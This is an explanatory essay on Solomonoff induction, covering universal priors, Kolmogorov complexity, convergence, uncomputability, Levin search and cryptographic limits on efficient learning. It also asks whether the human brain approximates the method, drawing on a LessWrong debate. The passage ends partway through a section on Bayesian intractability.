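# Does the human brain do anything like Solomonoff induction? Pattern-finding, logical uncertainty and the generality of human intelligence

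## What is Solomonoff induction?

Solomonoff induction is an idealised method for predicting what comes next in a series of observations. It takes every computer program that would have produced the observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and averages over what those programs output next. Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) published the method in 1964. He also founded algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the lengths of computer programs. No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and Solomonoff thought of it as a gold standard for the methods that people and machines can use.

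Some writers hold that human pattern-finding approximates Solomonoff induction. They think this ability, together with the ability to reason about unsettled mathematical claims, makes human intelligence general. Others reply that the brain does something different and that human intelligence is narrow. Judging either view requires knowing what Solomonoff induction does and what mathematicians have proved about it.

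### From Bayes' rule to programs

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that any problem of learning from experience can be framed as sequence prediction. To predict tomorrow's weather or the colour of the next raven, for example, one writes past observations as a string of symbols and estimates the probability of each possible next symbol. With a suitable code, the string needs only 0s and 1s.

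The standard tool for this is Bayes' rule. It starts with a set of hypotheses, each with a prior probability, which is the degree of belief in it before seeing any data. Each hypothesis also assigns a probability to the data. Multiplying these two numbers gives the hypothesis a score, and dividing that score by the total over all hypotheses gives the updated belief. Suppose a coin is either fair (prior 0.99) or two-headed (prior 0.01), and it lands heads five times. The fair hypothesis scores 0.99 × 1/32, or about 0.031, and the two-headed one scores 0.01, so the probability that the coin is two-headed rises from 1% to about 24%. The probability of a sixth head, averaged over both hypotheses using the updated beliefs, is about 62%. Dividing the total score for six heads by the total score for five gives the same figure, and Solomonoff's formula for prediction has this second form.

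Bayes' rule does not specify which hypotheses to consider or what priors to give them. Solomonoff considered every program. He fixed a universal machine, which is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program, and let each program stand for the hypothesis "this is what generates the data". The hypotheses therefore include every rule precise enough for a machine to follow. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964), he based the prior probability of a sequence on the lengths of the inputs that make the machine print it. He conceded in the paper's abstract that he had few rigorous results.

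The weights come from an argument about coin flips. Imagine feeding the machine random bits, one flip per bit. The chance that the flips spell out one particular program of n bits is 2^-n, so that is the program's weight. The Solomonoff prior of a string x, written M(x), is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

M(x) = the sum of 2^-length(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

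The sum counts only minimal programs, those that would no longer produce x if one cut bits off the end. Otherwise the same program would be counted repeatedly with useless bits attached. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that a preference for short programs follows from the counting, even though the argument starts by treating all long input strings as equally likely. A short program leaves more room for arbitrary padding, so more of the long strings begin with it.

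To predict, one divides. If x0 stands for the string x followed by a 0, then

probability that the next bit is 0, given x = M(x0) / M(x)

Some programs print x and then run forever without printing anything more, so M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x). A function with this property is a semimeasure, the term *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) uses in its definitions. One can rescale the two predictions so that they add up to one.

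The programs in the sum are deterministic, but a mixture of them can behave like a random source such as a biased coin. M agrees, up to a constant factor, with a second construction that Rathmanner and Hutter describe, a weighted average over all probabilistic sources that a machine can approximate from below.

### A worked prediction

Suppose the observations so far are 010101. Infinitely many programs print a string that begins this way. This example uses three of them, with invented lengths.

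| Program | Length | Weight | Weight in units of 2^-16 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 forever | 10 bits | 2^-10 | 64 | 0 |
| Print 010101, then 0s forever | 16 bits | 2^-16 | 1 | 0 |
| Print 010101, then 1s forever | 16 bits | 2^-16 | 1 | 1 |

All three programs fit the data perfectly, so their relative weights depend only on their lengths. In units of 2^-16, M(010101) is 64 + 1 + 1 = 66. Two of the programs continue with 0, so M(0101010) is 64 + 1 = 65. The probability that the next bit is 0 is therefore 65/66, or about 98.5%, and the probability that it is 1 is 1/66, or about 1.5%.

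If a 1 does turn up, "repeat 01" is eliminated, along with the program that continues with 0s. All the weight passes to the third program, which had little weight before. The method discards a program only when its output contradicts the data, however long the program is. Rathmanner and Hutter trace this approach to Epicurus, who advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, and William of Ockham, who advised preferring the simplest.

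### Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of machine

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. One thousand 9s in a row have a low K, because a one-line loop prints them. A thousand random digits have a K of roughly their own length, because no program can do much better than list them. The shortest program that outputs x has more weight in M(x) than any other single program, and *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) gives the rule of thumb that M(x) is roughly 2^-K(x). K is named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who proposed it in 1965. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Solomonoff had introduced it earlier, but only as an auxiliary concept for developing his prior.

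Program lengths depend on the machine. The ten bits for "repeat 01" were made up, and a different universal machine could need six bits or six hundred. The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. If A and B are universal machines, some program for B, of length c bits, interprets programs written for A. Any object that A can print with a program of n bits, B can then print with n + c bits by running the interpreter first. The same holds in the other direction with some other constant. So changing the machine alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, however long or complicated the object. Likewise, the prior M on B is always at least 2^-c times M on A, and the reverse holds with the other constant.

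A constant of a few thousand bits hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but it can determine the prediction for a string of six. If we swap two of the invented lengths, so that "repeat 01" takes 16 bits and "print 010101, then 1s forever" takes 10, the weights become 1, 1 and 64, and the probability of a 0 falls from 98.5% to 2/66, about 3%. Both machines are universal and satisfy the theorem, yet they make opposite predictions from the same data. One more 0 would correct the second machine, because it would rule out the program with most of the weight. A larger bias would take more data to undo.

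The bias has no upper limit, because for any string, however complex, some universal machine prints it from a one-bit program. Rathmanner and Hutter call this a philosophical nuisance, since such a machine would have to contain the string already. They propose considering only "natural" machines, those for which a short interpreter exists on some agreed reference machine. But they concede that there is no agreed reference machine and that choosing the most natural one would be circular. They consider this one of the field's outstanding problems, and it also affects claims about the brain.

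### The convergence theorem

The main reason to take the method seriously is a theorem that Solomonoff published in 1978. The worked example shows why the theorem holds in the simplest case, where the source has no randomness.

Suppose a ten-bit program prints the true sequence, 010101 and so on forever. The product of the probabilities that M gives to each correct bit in turn is at least M of the whole string so far. That never drops below 2^-10, the program's weight, because the program is always right and so keeps its weight. Each time M gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, the product falls by at least half, so this can happen at most ten times in the whole infinite sequence. Rathmanner and Hutter state the bound in another form, in which the total probability withheld from the correct bits, summed over all time, is at most K ln 2, where K is the complexity of the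 sequence. For ten bits, this is about 6.9.

The general theorem covers sources with chance in them. Let μ be the true source, a probability distribution over sequences that some program can compute, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest such program. At each step, take the probability that M gives to a 0, subtract the probability that μ gives to it, and square the difference. Average this over the sequences that μ might produce, then add up all the steps, forever. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, give the result in the form

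total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2)/2 × K(μ) + c

where c is a constant. (Rathmanner and Hutter count the error on both symbols, so their version lacks the division by two.) For a source of 100 bits, and leaving c aside, the total is about 35. That is a small number for an infinite series of predictions. It implies that the expected number of steps at which M is off by 0.1 or more is below 3,500.

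The central ingredient of the proof, according to *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors*, is that M(x) is at least 2^-K(μ) times μ(x) for every x, up to a constant factor. This holds because μ is one of the sources in the mixture. The logarithm of the ratio μ(x)/M(x) therefore exceeds K(μ) ln 2 by at most a constant. The average of that logarithm is a sum of one term for each step, and each term is at least twice the squared error at that step, so adding the terms gives the bound.

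The theorem makes few assumptions. The source can change over time, and its outputs can depend on one another. No one has to identify the right program, because the theorem is about the predictions of the whole mixture. The result also extends slightly beyond computable sources. Rathmanner and Hutter report that if any computable predictor converges to the true probabilities, M does too, even if no program computes the source itself. M still cannot predict a source whose outputs no computable predictor can anticipate.

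But the theorem bounds only the total error and barely constrains when the errors occur. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes the result as a justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity. Both conditions matter, because if K(μ) is a million bits, the bound permits hundreds of thousands of units of squared error, and a predictor that has seen only a thousand bits has no useful guarantee.

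After some data has been seen, the bound on future prediction error depends on the complexity of the source given that data. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a source that sends the same complicated image, of about a million bits, over and over. The bound is enormous before the first image and tiny after it, because "copy what came before" is a short program. If the future will look nothing like the past, the complexity given the data stays close to K(μ), and the past data hardly helps.

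The errors need not shrink smoothly either. After n ones in a row, the probability M gives to the next bit being 0 is 2^-K(n), up to a constant factor. The number 1,000,000 has a short description and 982,093 does not, so M gives a higher probability to a 0 after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, though both probabilities are tiny. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this as reasonable caution about simple numbers.

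### Why no computer can run it

To calculate M(010101) exactly, you would have to know, for every program, whether its output begins with 010101. A program that has run for a trillion steps without printing anything may be stuck in a loop or about to print. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can tell which in every case.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021), a popular exposition on the forum LessWrong, a user named gjm described the obvious way to approximate Solomonoff induction, which is to run more and more programs for longer and longer. Stage N runs all programs of up to N bits for N steps each and keeps those whose output matches the data. gjm also noted that this scheme has no bound on its error, since a shorter program that has so far printed nothing might still turn out to fit. Suppose the worked example also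 included a silent program of 8 bits, which has a weight of 256 in the units of the table. If it eventually prints 0101011, the probability of a 0 drops from 98.5% to 65/322, about 20%, and nobody watching the computation could have ruled this out beforehand.

Mathematicians have established how uncomputable the method is. An algorithm can approximate M(x) from below, with a running total that only rises and converges to the right value. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) proves that the prediction M(x0)/M(x) can't be approximated even in this way. The estimates of the numerator and denominator both rise, so their ratio can move either way. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) records that the prediction is "limit computable", which means that some algorithm produces guesses that converge to the right answer. (AIXI is Hutter's ideal agent, which chooses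 actions using a prior of the same kind.) But no algorithm can determine in general how close the current guess is. Kolmogorov complexity, by contrast, can be approximated only from above. An algorithm can keep finding shorter programs for an object, but none can confirm in every case that the latest is the shortest.

No computable predictor, however cleverly programmed, can match M on every computable sequence. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, the bit to which it assigns the lower probability. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, and the predictor never assigns the correct bit a probability above one half. But M would learn to predict this sequence, by the convergence theorem.

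Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that two common defences of Solomonoff induction are in tension. Defenders answer the objection that the prior depends on an arbitrary machine by noting that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate. They answer the objection that nobody can compute the prior by pointing to computable approximations, but these do not always converge with one another. Anyone who relies on an approximation therefore needs a separate argument that the choice of machine will stop mattering as data accumulate.

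## How did the question about the brain arise, and what would count as a yes?

In February 2015, users of LessWrong argued about whether the human brain could be one of these computable approximations. They were commenting on a post about something else, *Computation complexity of AGI design*. The post was written by Vanessa Kosoy (then using the name Squark), a researcher in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend.

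The post is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that could handle as wide a range of tasks as a person can. Kosoy argued that finding such a program from scratch may well be computationally intractable, meaning that no realistic amount of computing would be enough. One reason she gave was that a program able to solve every problem would be a "magic wand", and such things tend to be mathematically impossible. Another was the amount of computation Solomonoff induction needs. Limiting every program to T steps makes the method computable, but trying them all takes about T × 2^T steps, which is more than 10^32 for T = 100. She also pointed to logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about claims whose truth is fixed by logic or calculation but which the reasoner has not yet worked out, such as whether 1,000,003 is prime.

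Evolution produced people anyway, which is a difficulty for this argument. Kosoy attributed this to luck. She argued that in an infinite universe even an extremely improbable step happens somewhere, and only the creatures it produces exist to ask about it. She later added a note saying that she had badly oversimplified this part, and in the comments she called her case for intractability "handwaving".

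The question about the brain arose when a commenter asked why the same arguments did not rule out search engines, object recognition and chess programs, which people had already built. The commenter also asked what was special about the things humans do.

Kosoy replied that narrow programs do nothing like Solomonoff induction and do not evaluate logical uncertainties. She wrote that humans are very good at finding patterns, "which is very close to Solomonoff induction". She added that they reason easily about uncertain logical claims and solve problems in far more domains than narrow programs or animals do. A critic answered that it was not clear that any part of the brain does anything theoretically similar to Solomonoff induction. The critic also called human intelligence narrow, arguing that a computable version of AIXI is provably better at general problem solving.

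Kosoy and the critic were partly talking about different things. When the critic objected that there are many kinds of pattern matching, Kosoy explained that she meant patterns that language or logic can express, such as every number in a sequence being prime or every shape in a collection being convex. She thought that only constructions akin to Solomonoff induction and Kolmogorov complexity could model such patterns, while the critic thought that ordinary statistical methods could learn them too. Her examples concern which patterns people can find and how a theorist should describe them, but the critic's original denial was about what the brain carries out. A brain might find these patterns by a process that looks nothing like Solomonoff induction, in which case both would have been partly right.

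### Four readings of "approximates"

The brain does not literally perform Solomonoff induction, because the method uses infinitely many programs and no computer can run it. The dispute is therefore about what "very close" means. It could mean at least four things, and different evidence bears on each.

| Reading | Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The brain produces program-like rules, tests them against the observations and keeps those that fit | People take longer when they have more candidate rules to eliminate, and their mistakes follow rules that fitted the earlier data | Each person's accuracy improves gradually, with no sign of rules being tried and dropped |
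| Weighting | Among rules that fit equally well, people give more belief to the shorter ones | Belief falls as rules get longer, in a description language that the researchers chose beforehand | Familiarity or usefulness predicts belief better than length does |
| Prediction | People's forecasts are close to those of the Solomonoff prior, whatever happens inside the brain | Forecasts track a computable approximation on a machine that the researchers chose beforehand | Forecasts differ from it in a consistent way, and more data does not close the gap |
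| Range | Given enough data, people can learn any pattern that a program can generate | People learn sequences from many unrelated kinds of program, including unfamiliar ones | People never learn some sequence that a short program prints |

A yes to one of these doesn't imply a yes to the others. Someone who had memorised the right forecasts from a table would satisfy Prediction without searching. Someone who considered only repeating patterns could satisfy Weighting by preferring the short ones, but would fail Range because they would miss the primes. Range also doesn't require a preference for short programs. An ideal predictor that gave every program some positive weight would still learn every computable sequence, though the bound on its errors would depend on those weights instead of on program length.

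In its strict form, Range is false of any computable predictor, because the predictor will fail on a sequence that always contradicts its predictions. So if a computer could in principle calculate what a person will predict, some computable sequence exists that this person would never learn. On its own this is a minor problem, because the obvious program for printing the sequence contains a simulation of the person, and nobody will meet such a sequence in daily life. But defenders of Range have to weaken the claim to "a very wide range of patterns" and say how wide.

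Weighting is easiest to see in Kosoy's example of the primes. Suppose someone reads out whole numbers between 0 and 999. Specifying an arbitrary one takes about 10 bits. Only 168 of the thousand numbers are prime, so if we already know that a number is prime, specifying it takes about 7.4 bits. The rule "they are all prime" therefore saves roughly 2.6 bits per number, but we also have to state the rule once. If stating it takes 40 bits, using the rule makes the total description shorter after 16 numbers. If it takes 12 bits, five numbers are enough.

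So a person who guesses "all prime" after five numbers could be following the length rule exactly, if "prime" has a short description in whatever language their brain uses. That's plausible for someone who learned the word at school. It also leaves a defender of Weighting a lot of freedom, because we can't say how quickly people should spot the primes until we know how long each concept's description is in that language.

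### The brain as the universal machine

One LessWrong user took this freedom to an extreme by asking whether a human brain could serve as the universal machine. In this thought experiment, a simulated person in an empty room with an endless notebook receives instructions in English and writes down a coded stream of sights and sounds. This counts as a universal machine if the person never tires and can obey an instruction such as "run the following program".

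If the brain is the machine used to measure simplicity, the hypothesis that the woman at the end of the street is a witch and caused whatever happened is one short sentence. A program in an ordinary programming language would have to define a woman, a street and a spell, but the brain already has those concepts, so the sentence doesn't need to define them. This makes the hypothesis one of the simplest available, even though Solomonoff's method was meant to penalise it.

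Another user in the discussion gave a partial answer to this. A hypothesis has to reproduce the observations, and the sentence about the witch doesn't do that until someone specifies what she did and how it led to these particular sights and sounds. If the data are a video of a walk through a building, nearly all of it is walls and floors, and mentioning a witch doesn't help compress them. A witch works best as an explanation for strange, rare events, which are the kind people have in fact attributed to witches.

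The same user noted that a brain is more like the result of learning than the starting point. If we let a brain that already has opinions decide what is simple, we count the evidence behind those opinions twice and build in their mistakes.

These replies limit the damage in the case of the witch. The general problem is worse, and we can show it with a small construction. Take a gambler who always thinks that a change is due. Whatever the last symbol was, he gives an 80% probability to the other one. (For the very first symbol he says 50%.) Let p(x) be the probability that his rule gives to a string x. Now build a machine that reads the first 100 bits of its input as a header:

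- If the header is 100 ones, the machine runs the rest of the input on some ordinary universal machine.
- With any other header, the machine treats the rest of the input as coin flips and uses them to generate a sequence with exactly the gambler's probabilities.

This machine is universal, since the header of 100 ones lets it run any program. Its Solomonoff prior is

M(x) = (1 − 2^-100) × p(x) + 2^-100 × (the ordinary machine's M(x))

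The second term is negligible at first, so a perfect Solomonoff inductor using this machine makes the gambler's forecasts. A long run of zeros would eventually correct it. Each zero after the first divides p(x) by five, while the second term shrinks little because the ordinary machine has a short program for "all zeros". But the second term can overtake the first only after more than 40 zeros in a row, and a longer header delays this for as long as we like.

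The gambler's case generalizes to any computable forecasting method that never gives zero probability to what then happens. For any finite experiment, some universal machine makes Solomonoff induction agree with that method almost perfectly. If a defender of Prediction may choose the machine after seeing the results, the claim is true of everyone, including people who forecast terribly, and no experiment could count against it. Weighting has the same weakness, because we can always choose a language that gives short descriptions to whatever someone believes.

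People have used this escape. In another LessWrong discussion, one participant offered human biases as evidence that the brain does not run anything like AIXI. The other replied that some of those biases might come from poor priors or from giving some models the wrong weight. That could well be true in particular cases, but anyone who is free to adjust the prior can explain any bias this way, including ones nobody has discovered yet.

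Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the description language before looking at the forecasts it is meant to explain. They could estimate it from one set of tasks and then use it unchanged to predict what people do on another. They should also keep it small, since a language with a separate symbol for each pattern in the experiment explains nothing. They shouldn't pick a machine because its short programs look simple to us, since the claim under test is that human judgements of simplicity agree with program length, and this choice would guarantee that agreement. A standard machine from a computability textbook is probably the most neutral option, although nobody has shown that it is free of odd biases either.

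### Neth's dilemma

Even if we fix the machine, a brain can only approximate Solomonoff induction, which is why the tension that Neth identified matters. The first half of his argument is about exact Solomonoff priors. If two of these are defined on different machines, each assigns every outcome at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other assigns, so neither gives zero probability to something that has positive probability under the other. A standard theorem in Bayesian statistics then guarantees, with probability one under either prior, that their forecasts converge as both are updated on more of the same data.

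Computable approximations do not have this property. A computable predictor gives the first n bits of the sequence built to defeat it a probability of at most 2^-n, so it gives the whole sequence a probability of zero. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published this argument in 1963. Neth adds that different approximations can give zero probability to different sequences. Two approximations can therefore disagree about what is possible, and shared evidence is then not guaranteed to bring them together. He cites a 2018 theorem by Nielsen and Stewart. If one forecaster gives a positive probability to something that another rules out, the first must also give a positive probability to the same evidence driving the two of them towards maximal disagreement.

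A toy example shows how this can happen. Ann and Ben watch a sequence with a 1 at every prime position and a 0 everywhere else, which begins 011010100010. Ann considers two kinds of source, a fair coin and any pattern that repeats after at most ten symbols. Ben considers the same sources but also gives a 1% prior to "1s at the prime positions". The first twelve symbols rule out all the repeating patterns, so Ann is left with the coin and will always give the next symbol a 50% chance of being a 1. After 20 symbols, Ben is more than 99.99% sure of his rule. Ann and Ben will never agree, even though both have applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same data.

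A defender of Solomonoff induction therefore has to choose between two reasons for valuing it. One is that it can learn any computable pattern and that the choice of machine eventually stops mattering, but a method with those properties is essentially uncomputable, so no brain can have them. The other is that we can approximate it, but then the choice of machine, and of where to stop the calculation, may matter forever. Requiring all approximations to agree on what is possible doesn't help, because they would then all miss some computable pattern that the method was supposed to learn.

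Neth considers the response that a person could hold the Solomonoff prior itself and use computable approximations only to work out and report what it implies. He doubts this is possible, because it seems likely that any physical agent can represent and act on only a computable prior. I find it hard to see what fact about a finite brain could make its prior the uncomputable one.

 

The best reply is to accept the second option and deny that it undermines the claim about the brain. Neth argues against a universal prior that anyone ought to adopt, whereas the claim about the brain describes how people actually learn. That claim is compatible with human learners having blind spots, and with people who have different concepts sometimes failing to converge. Ann and Ben can reasonably represent two people, only one of whom has heard of prime numbers.

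A limited learner also keeps more of Solomonoff's guarantee than the dilemma might suggest. The proof of the convergence theorem requires the mixture to contain the true source, but not every program. If a learner gives the true source a prior weight of w, the total expected squared error over all time is at most ½ ln(1/w). For Ben's 1%, this is about 2.3. Two learners who both include the true source will converge to it, and so to each other. Ann and Ben would soon agree about any pattern that repeats after ten symbols or fewer, if both gave it some weight at the start. Lasting disagreement of the kind Neth describes can arise only if at least one of them has left out the true source.

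But the weaker guarantee holds for any Bayesian learner with any list of hypotheses, whether or not it favours short ones, so it doesn't specifically support the comparison with Solomonoff induction. How well the learner does depends on which hypotheses are on its list and how much weight each one gets. Solomonoff's theory doesn't specify what is on the human list, and we need experiments on people to find out whether that list is long and whether description length determines the weights.

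## Could a brain with limited time approximate it?

A learner can use a long list of hypotheses only if it can work through them in time. No computer can finish exact Solomonoff induction. *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) recounts that, to get around this, Solomonoff suggested in his 1964 paper that we count only programs that print the data within a fixed number of steps, T.

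This is time-bounded induction. It works like the earlier example with 010101, except that it discards programs that have produced no output after T steps, so there is no need to keep running them.

The time limit excludes only patterns that take more than T steps to generate. If the true source can print the whole sequence within T steps, it stays in the mixture, and the convergence theorem's bound on prediction error still applies.

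The trouble is the number of programs. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so running each one for T steps takes T × 2^n steps, and every extra bit doubles the work. (The figure of T × 2^T in *Computation complexity of AGI design* comes from the same count without a separate limit on length, since a program can read at most T bits in T steps.)

To estimate how far a brain could get by trying every program, suppose it performs 10^15 basic operations a second and spends 1,000 of them on each program. The speed is an assumption. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (Özkural, 2011) takes 100 teraflops, or 10^14 arithmetic operations a second, as the human level. The table uses both speeds.

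| Program length | Number of programs | Time at 10^15 operations a second | Time at 10^14 operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1.1 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10^18 | 13 days | 133 days |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 38,000 years | 380,000 years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 billion years | 400 billion years |

Forty billion years is about three times the age of the universe, and 100 bits is twelve and a half characters of ordinary text. The uncertainty about the brain's speed makes little difference, because a brain ten times faster could get through programs only 3.3 bits longer in the same time. At 10^15 operations a second, ten seconds of thought would cover all programs of 43 bits. Eighty years of nonstop searching would extend that to about 71 bits.

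### Levin search

A limit of 1,000 steps is too generous for programs that are stuck in a loop and too strict for slow programs that would eventually succeed. In 1973 Leonid Levin published a search method that doesn't need a fixed limit. It shares out the time in proportion to the programs' weights:

1. Choose a budget of B steps.
2. Run every program of n bits for B × 2^-n steps, skip the programs whose share is less than one step, and check whether any output matches the data.
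3. If none does, double B and start again.

The shares never add up to more than B, provided that no program is the beginning of another program.

Suppose a 10-bit program prints the data after 50 steps. It gets 1/1,024 of every budget, so the budget must be at least 51,200 steps. If the budget starts at 1,024 steps and doubles each round, the first one large enough is 65,536, which gives the program 64 steps. In that round, an 8-bit program stuck in a loop uses only 256 steps, and no program longer than 16 bits runs.

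In general, a program of n bits that needs t steps succeeds in the first round whose budget is at least t × 2^n. Özkural gives twice this number as the upper limit on the search time. That limit covers the final round, and including the earlier rounds can at most double it.

Levin's complexity measures the same cost in bits. For a given object, it is the smallest value of

length of the program + log2(running time)

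over all programs that output the object. In the example the sum is 10 + log2(50), or about 15.6, and 2^15.6 is roughly the 51,200 steps that the program needed as a budget.

Levin complexity and Kolmogorov complexity can rank programs differently. Suppose a 30-bit program runs for 2^40 steps and a 45-bit program prints the same thing in 2^10 steps. The 30-bit program is simpler by Kolmogorov complexity, which counts only length. But its Levin score is 70 (30 + 40), against 55 (45 + 10) for the longer program, so the search finds the longer one about 33,000 times sooner. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Levin complexity is computable. Once a search has found one program that prints the object, only finitely many combinations of length and running time could give a lower score, and a computer can check them all.

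A commenter on *Computation complexity of AGI design* objected that the logarithm makes time count for almost nothing. The commenter estimated that 2^100 years of computing adds only about 160 bits, while writing down a large logic problem can take several kilobytes. For blind search, though, the logarithm weighs time correctly against length, because an extra bit of length doubles the number of candidates and so adds as much work as doubling the running time.

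Levin search stops at the first program that fits, whereas Solomonoff induction averages over all programs that fit. Özkural notes that the search can continue in order to collect alternatives, but the search time would still be exponential. For a source with a complexity of 400 bits, he estimates that the search would take about 2^400 times the running time of the solution, which he considers impossible in the observed universe.

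The obvious way to speed up the search is to make the programs shorter. If "is prime" takes 12 bits in someone's description language instead of 40, the search for that rule becomes 2^28 (about 270 million) times shorter.

### Why there is probably no shortcut

All these figures are for searches that try programs one after another. Many problems have much better methods than trying every possibility. Sorting a list, for example, doesn't require trying every possible order. A clever algorithm, or a brain, might arrive at the predictions of time-bounded induction without trying the programs one by one.

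No one has proved that an efficient approximation of Solomonoff induction is impossible, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. Hirahara and Nanashima note that an efficient approximation would be easy to build if P = NP, meaning that computers could efficiently solve every problem whose solutions they can efficiently check. A proof that no efficient approximation exists would therefore also prove that P and NP differ, which mathematicians have been trying to do since the 1970s.

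Cryptography still gives good reason to doubt the shortcut. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to undo for typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate, because no one knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. One can build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function. This is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long stream of bits that no efficient test can tell from coin flips.

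Suppose a generator takes 1,000 bits to write down and uses a 256-bit seed. Together they form a 1,256-bit program that quickly prints the whole stream, say a million bits. If T is large enough for this program to run, time-bounded induction includes it with a weight of 2^-1256. By the same argument as for the ten-bit program in the first section, the method can give the correct bit a probability of one half or less at most 1,256 times. If it always predicts the likelier bit, it gets more than 99.8% of the stream right.

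An efficient predictor gets about 50% right. If it did noticeably better, its success rate would itself be an efficient test for telling the stream from coin flips, and no such test exists. So if one-way functions exist, no efficient method can match time-bounded induction on every source that has a short, fast program. (Strictly, the theorem describes what happens as seeds get longer, and it guarantees nothing about a seed of 256 bits in particular.)

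Settling for rough predictions doesn't make universal learning efficient. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) notes that if one-way functions exist, there is no efficient universal learner, even one that may make errors of a fixed size, fail a fixed share of the time and see a large number of observations.

The argument applies to brains if an ordinary computer could efficiently simulate one. It would then be a more serious problem for the Range reading, on which people can learn any pattern that a program can generate, than the sequence built to contradict one person's predictions. A short program can generate a pseudorandom stream without simulating anyone's brain, and nobody could learn to predict the stream. Such streams are also common, since encrypted internet traffic depends on them.

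This is less of a problem for claims about everyday prediction, because someone who gives every bit of the stream a 50% chance of being a 1 predicts about as well as any efficient method could.

### What would follow if cryptography failed

Impagliazzo and Levin (1990), in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*, claimed that "universal extrapolation is possible precisely when cryptography is not". Universal extrapolation is their name for prediction with a time-bounded version of the Solomonoff prior.

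They treat running a program for T steps as an easy-to-compute function, with the program as input and its printout as output. If there are no one-way functions, an efficient algorithm can invert this function for typical printouts, which means it can find programs that print the data.

The time-bounded prior of some data can be estimated using a randomly chosen formula that stretches short strings into longer inputs for the machine. The estimate comes from the shortest string that, once stretched, makes the machine print the data. For at least two thirds of the formulas, that string's length is within three bits of −log2 of the prior.

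This is an average-case result. The algorithm may fail on a small share of the sequences that an efficient random process would produce. Impagliazzo and Levin left the proofs for a later version, and Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) supplied what they call the first written proof in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*. (Pessiland is Impagliazzo's name for a hypothetical world in which many problems are hard on average but cryptography is impossible anyway.)

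*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) linked the question to measuring simplicity. Universal extrapolation is infeasible exactly when every efficient algorithm for computing time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity gets a noticeable share of random strings wrong.

The running time of the learner in the 2023 paper grows exponentially with the "computational depth" of the information hidden in the source. An object's depth is roughly how much longer the shortest program that prints it becomes when the program must finish within a time limit. A thousand coin flips have little depth, because no program compresses them much. A thousand 9s also have little depth, because a short program prints them quickly. A deep string has a short program that runs slowly, and no fast program is nearly as short.

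Efficient random processes rarely produce deep strings. Beyond a threshold set by the process's running time, the upper bound on the probability of producing one halves with each additional bit of depth. So if one-way functions don't exist, the learner is fast for typical sources, though it does no better than brute force on a very deep string.

A worst-case guarantee has to cover every source that has a fast program, including the rare deep ones. Hirahara and Nanashima proved one in 2025 under a stronger assumption, that an efficient algorithm can estimate the time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of every string to within a small margin. If so, a single efficient algorithm can predict every such source at nearly all positions, barring bad luck in the source's own random choices. For a fixed accuracy and confidence, the number of observations needed grows in proportion to the length of the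 source's program, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

This assumption would fail if one-way functions exist, and it could fail even if they don't. Breaking all cryptography would therefore give us the average-case learner but not necessarily the worst-case one. Most computer scientists expect one-way functions to exist, in which case neither learner is possible.

Hirahara and Nanashima's 2025 paper also has a result that depends on no unproven assumption. They construct a family of efficient algorithms without reference to any particular source. If some efficient method can predict a source's next bits to any fixed accuracy, so can a member of this family.

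To avoid explaining the whole past at once, the construction cuts the sequence into short blocks and treats everything before the current block as a reference text that programs can consult freely. It then runs random programs until one prints the part of the current block that has already appeared, and uses whatever that program prints next as the prediction. With 20 bits to match, this takes on the order of a million tries, however long the past is.

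The method succeeds on a source if fast programs can compress its blocks one at a time, on average, using the earlier blocks. Hirahara and Nanashima prove that the sources meeting this condition are exactly those that some efficient method can predict. A pseudorandom stream fails the condition. The million bits together have a 1,256-bit description, but a fast program can't use the earlier bits to compress the next 20.

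A defender of the comparison with the brain could adopt this standard and claim only that people predict about as well as any efficient method could. The cryptographic argument doesn't rule out that claim, but the theorem doesn't support it, because it shows that such predictors exist, not that brains are among them. Hirahara and Nanashima also concede that their algorithm may be too slow to be practical, because its running time includes a large constant.

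### Does a smaller set of hypotheses help?

Many cognitive scientists model the mind as a Bayesian learner that considers far fewer hypotheses than Solomonoff induction does. These models can still require too much calculation, and the usual reply is that the brain only approximates the answer. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that this reply isn't enough.

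Their example is the problem of finding the most probable explanation for a set of observations. An explanation is a combination of hypotheses, each marked true or false, and a given network records how the hypotheses and observations depend on one another. A doctor who considers 30 conditions, any number of which a patient might have at once, faces 2^30 combinations, or about a billion.

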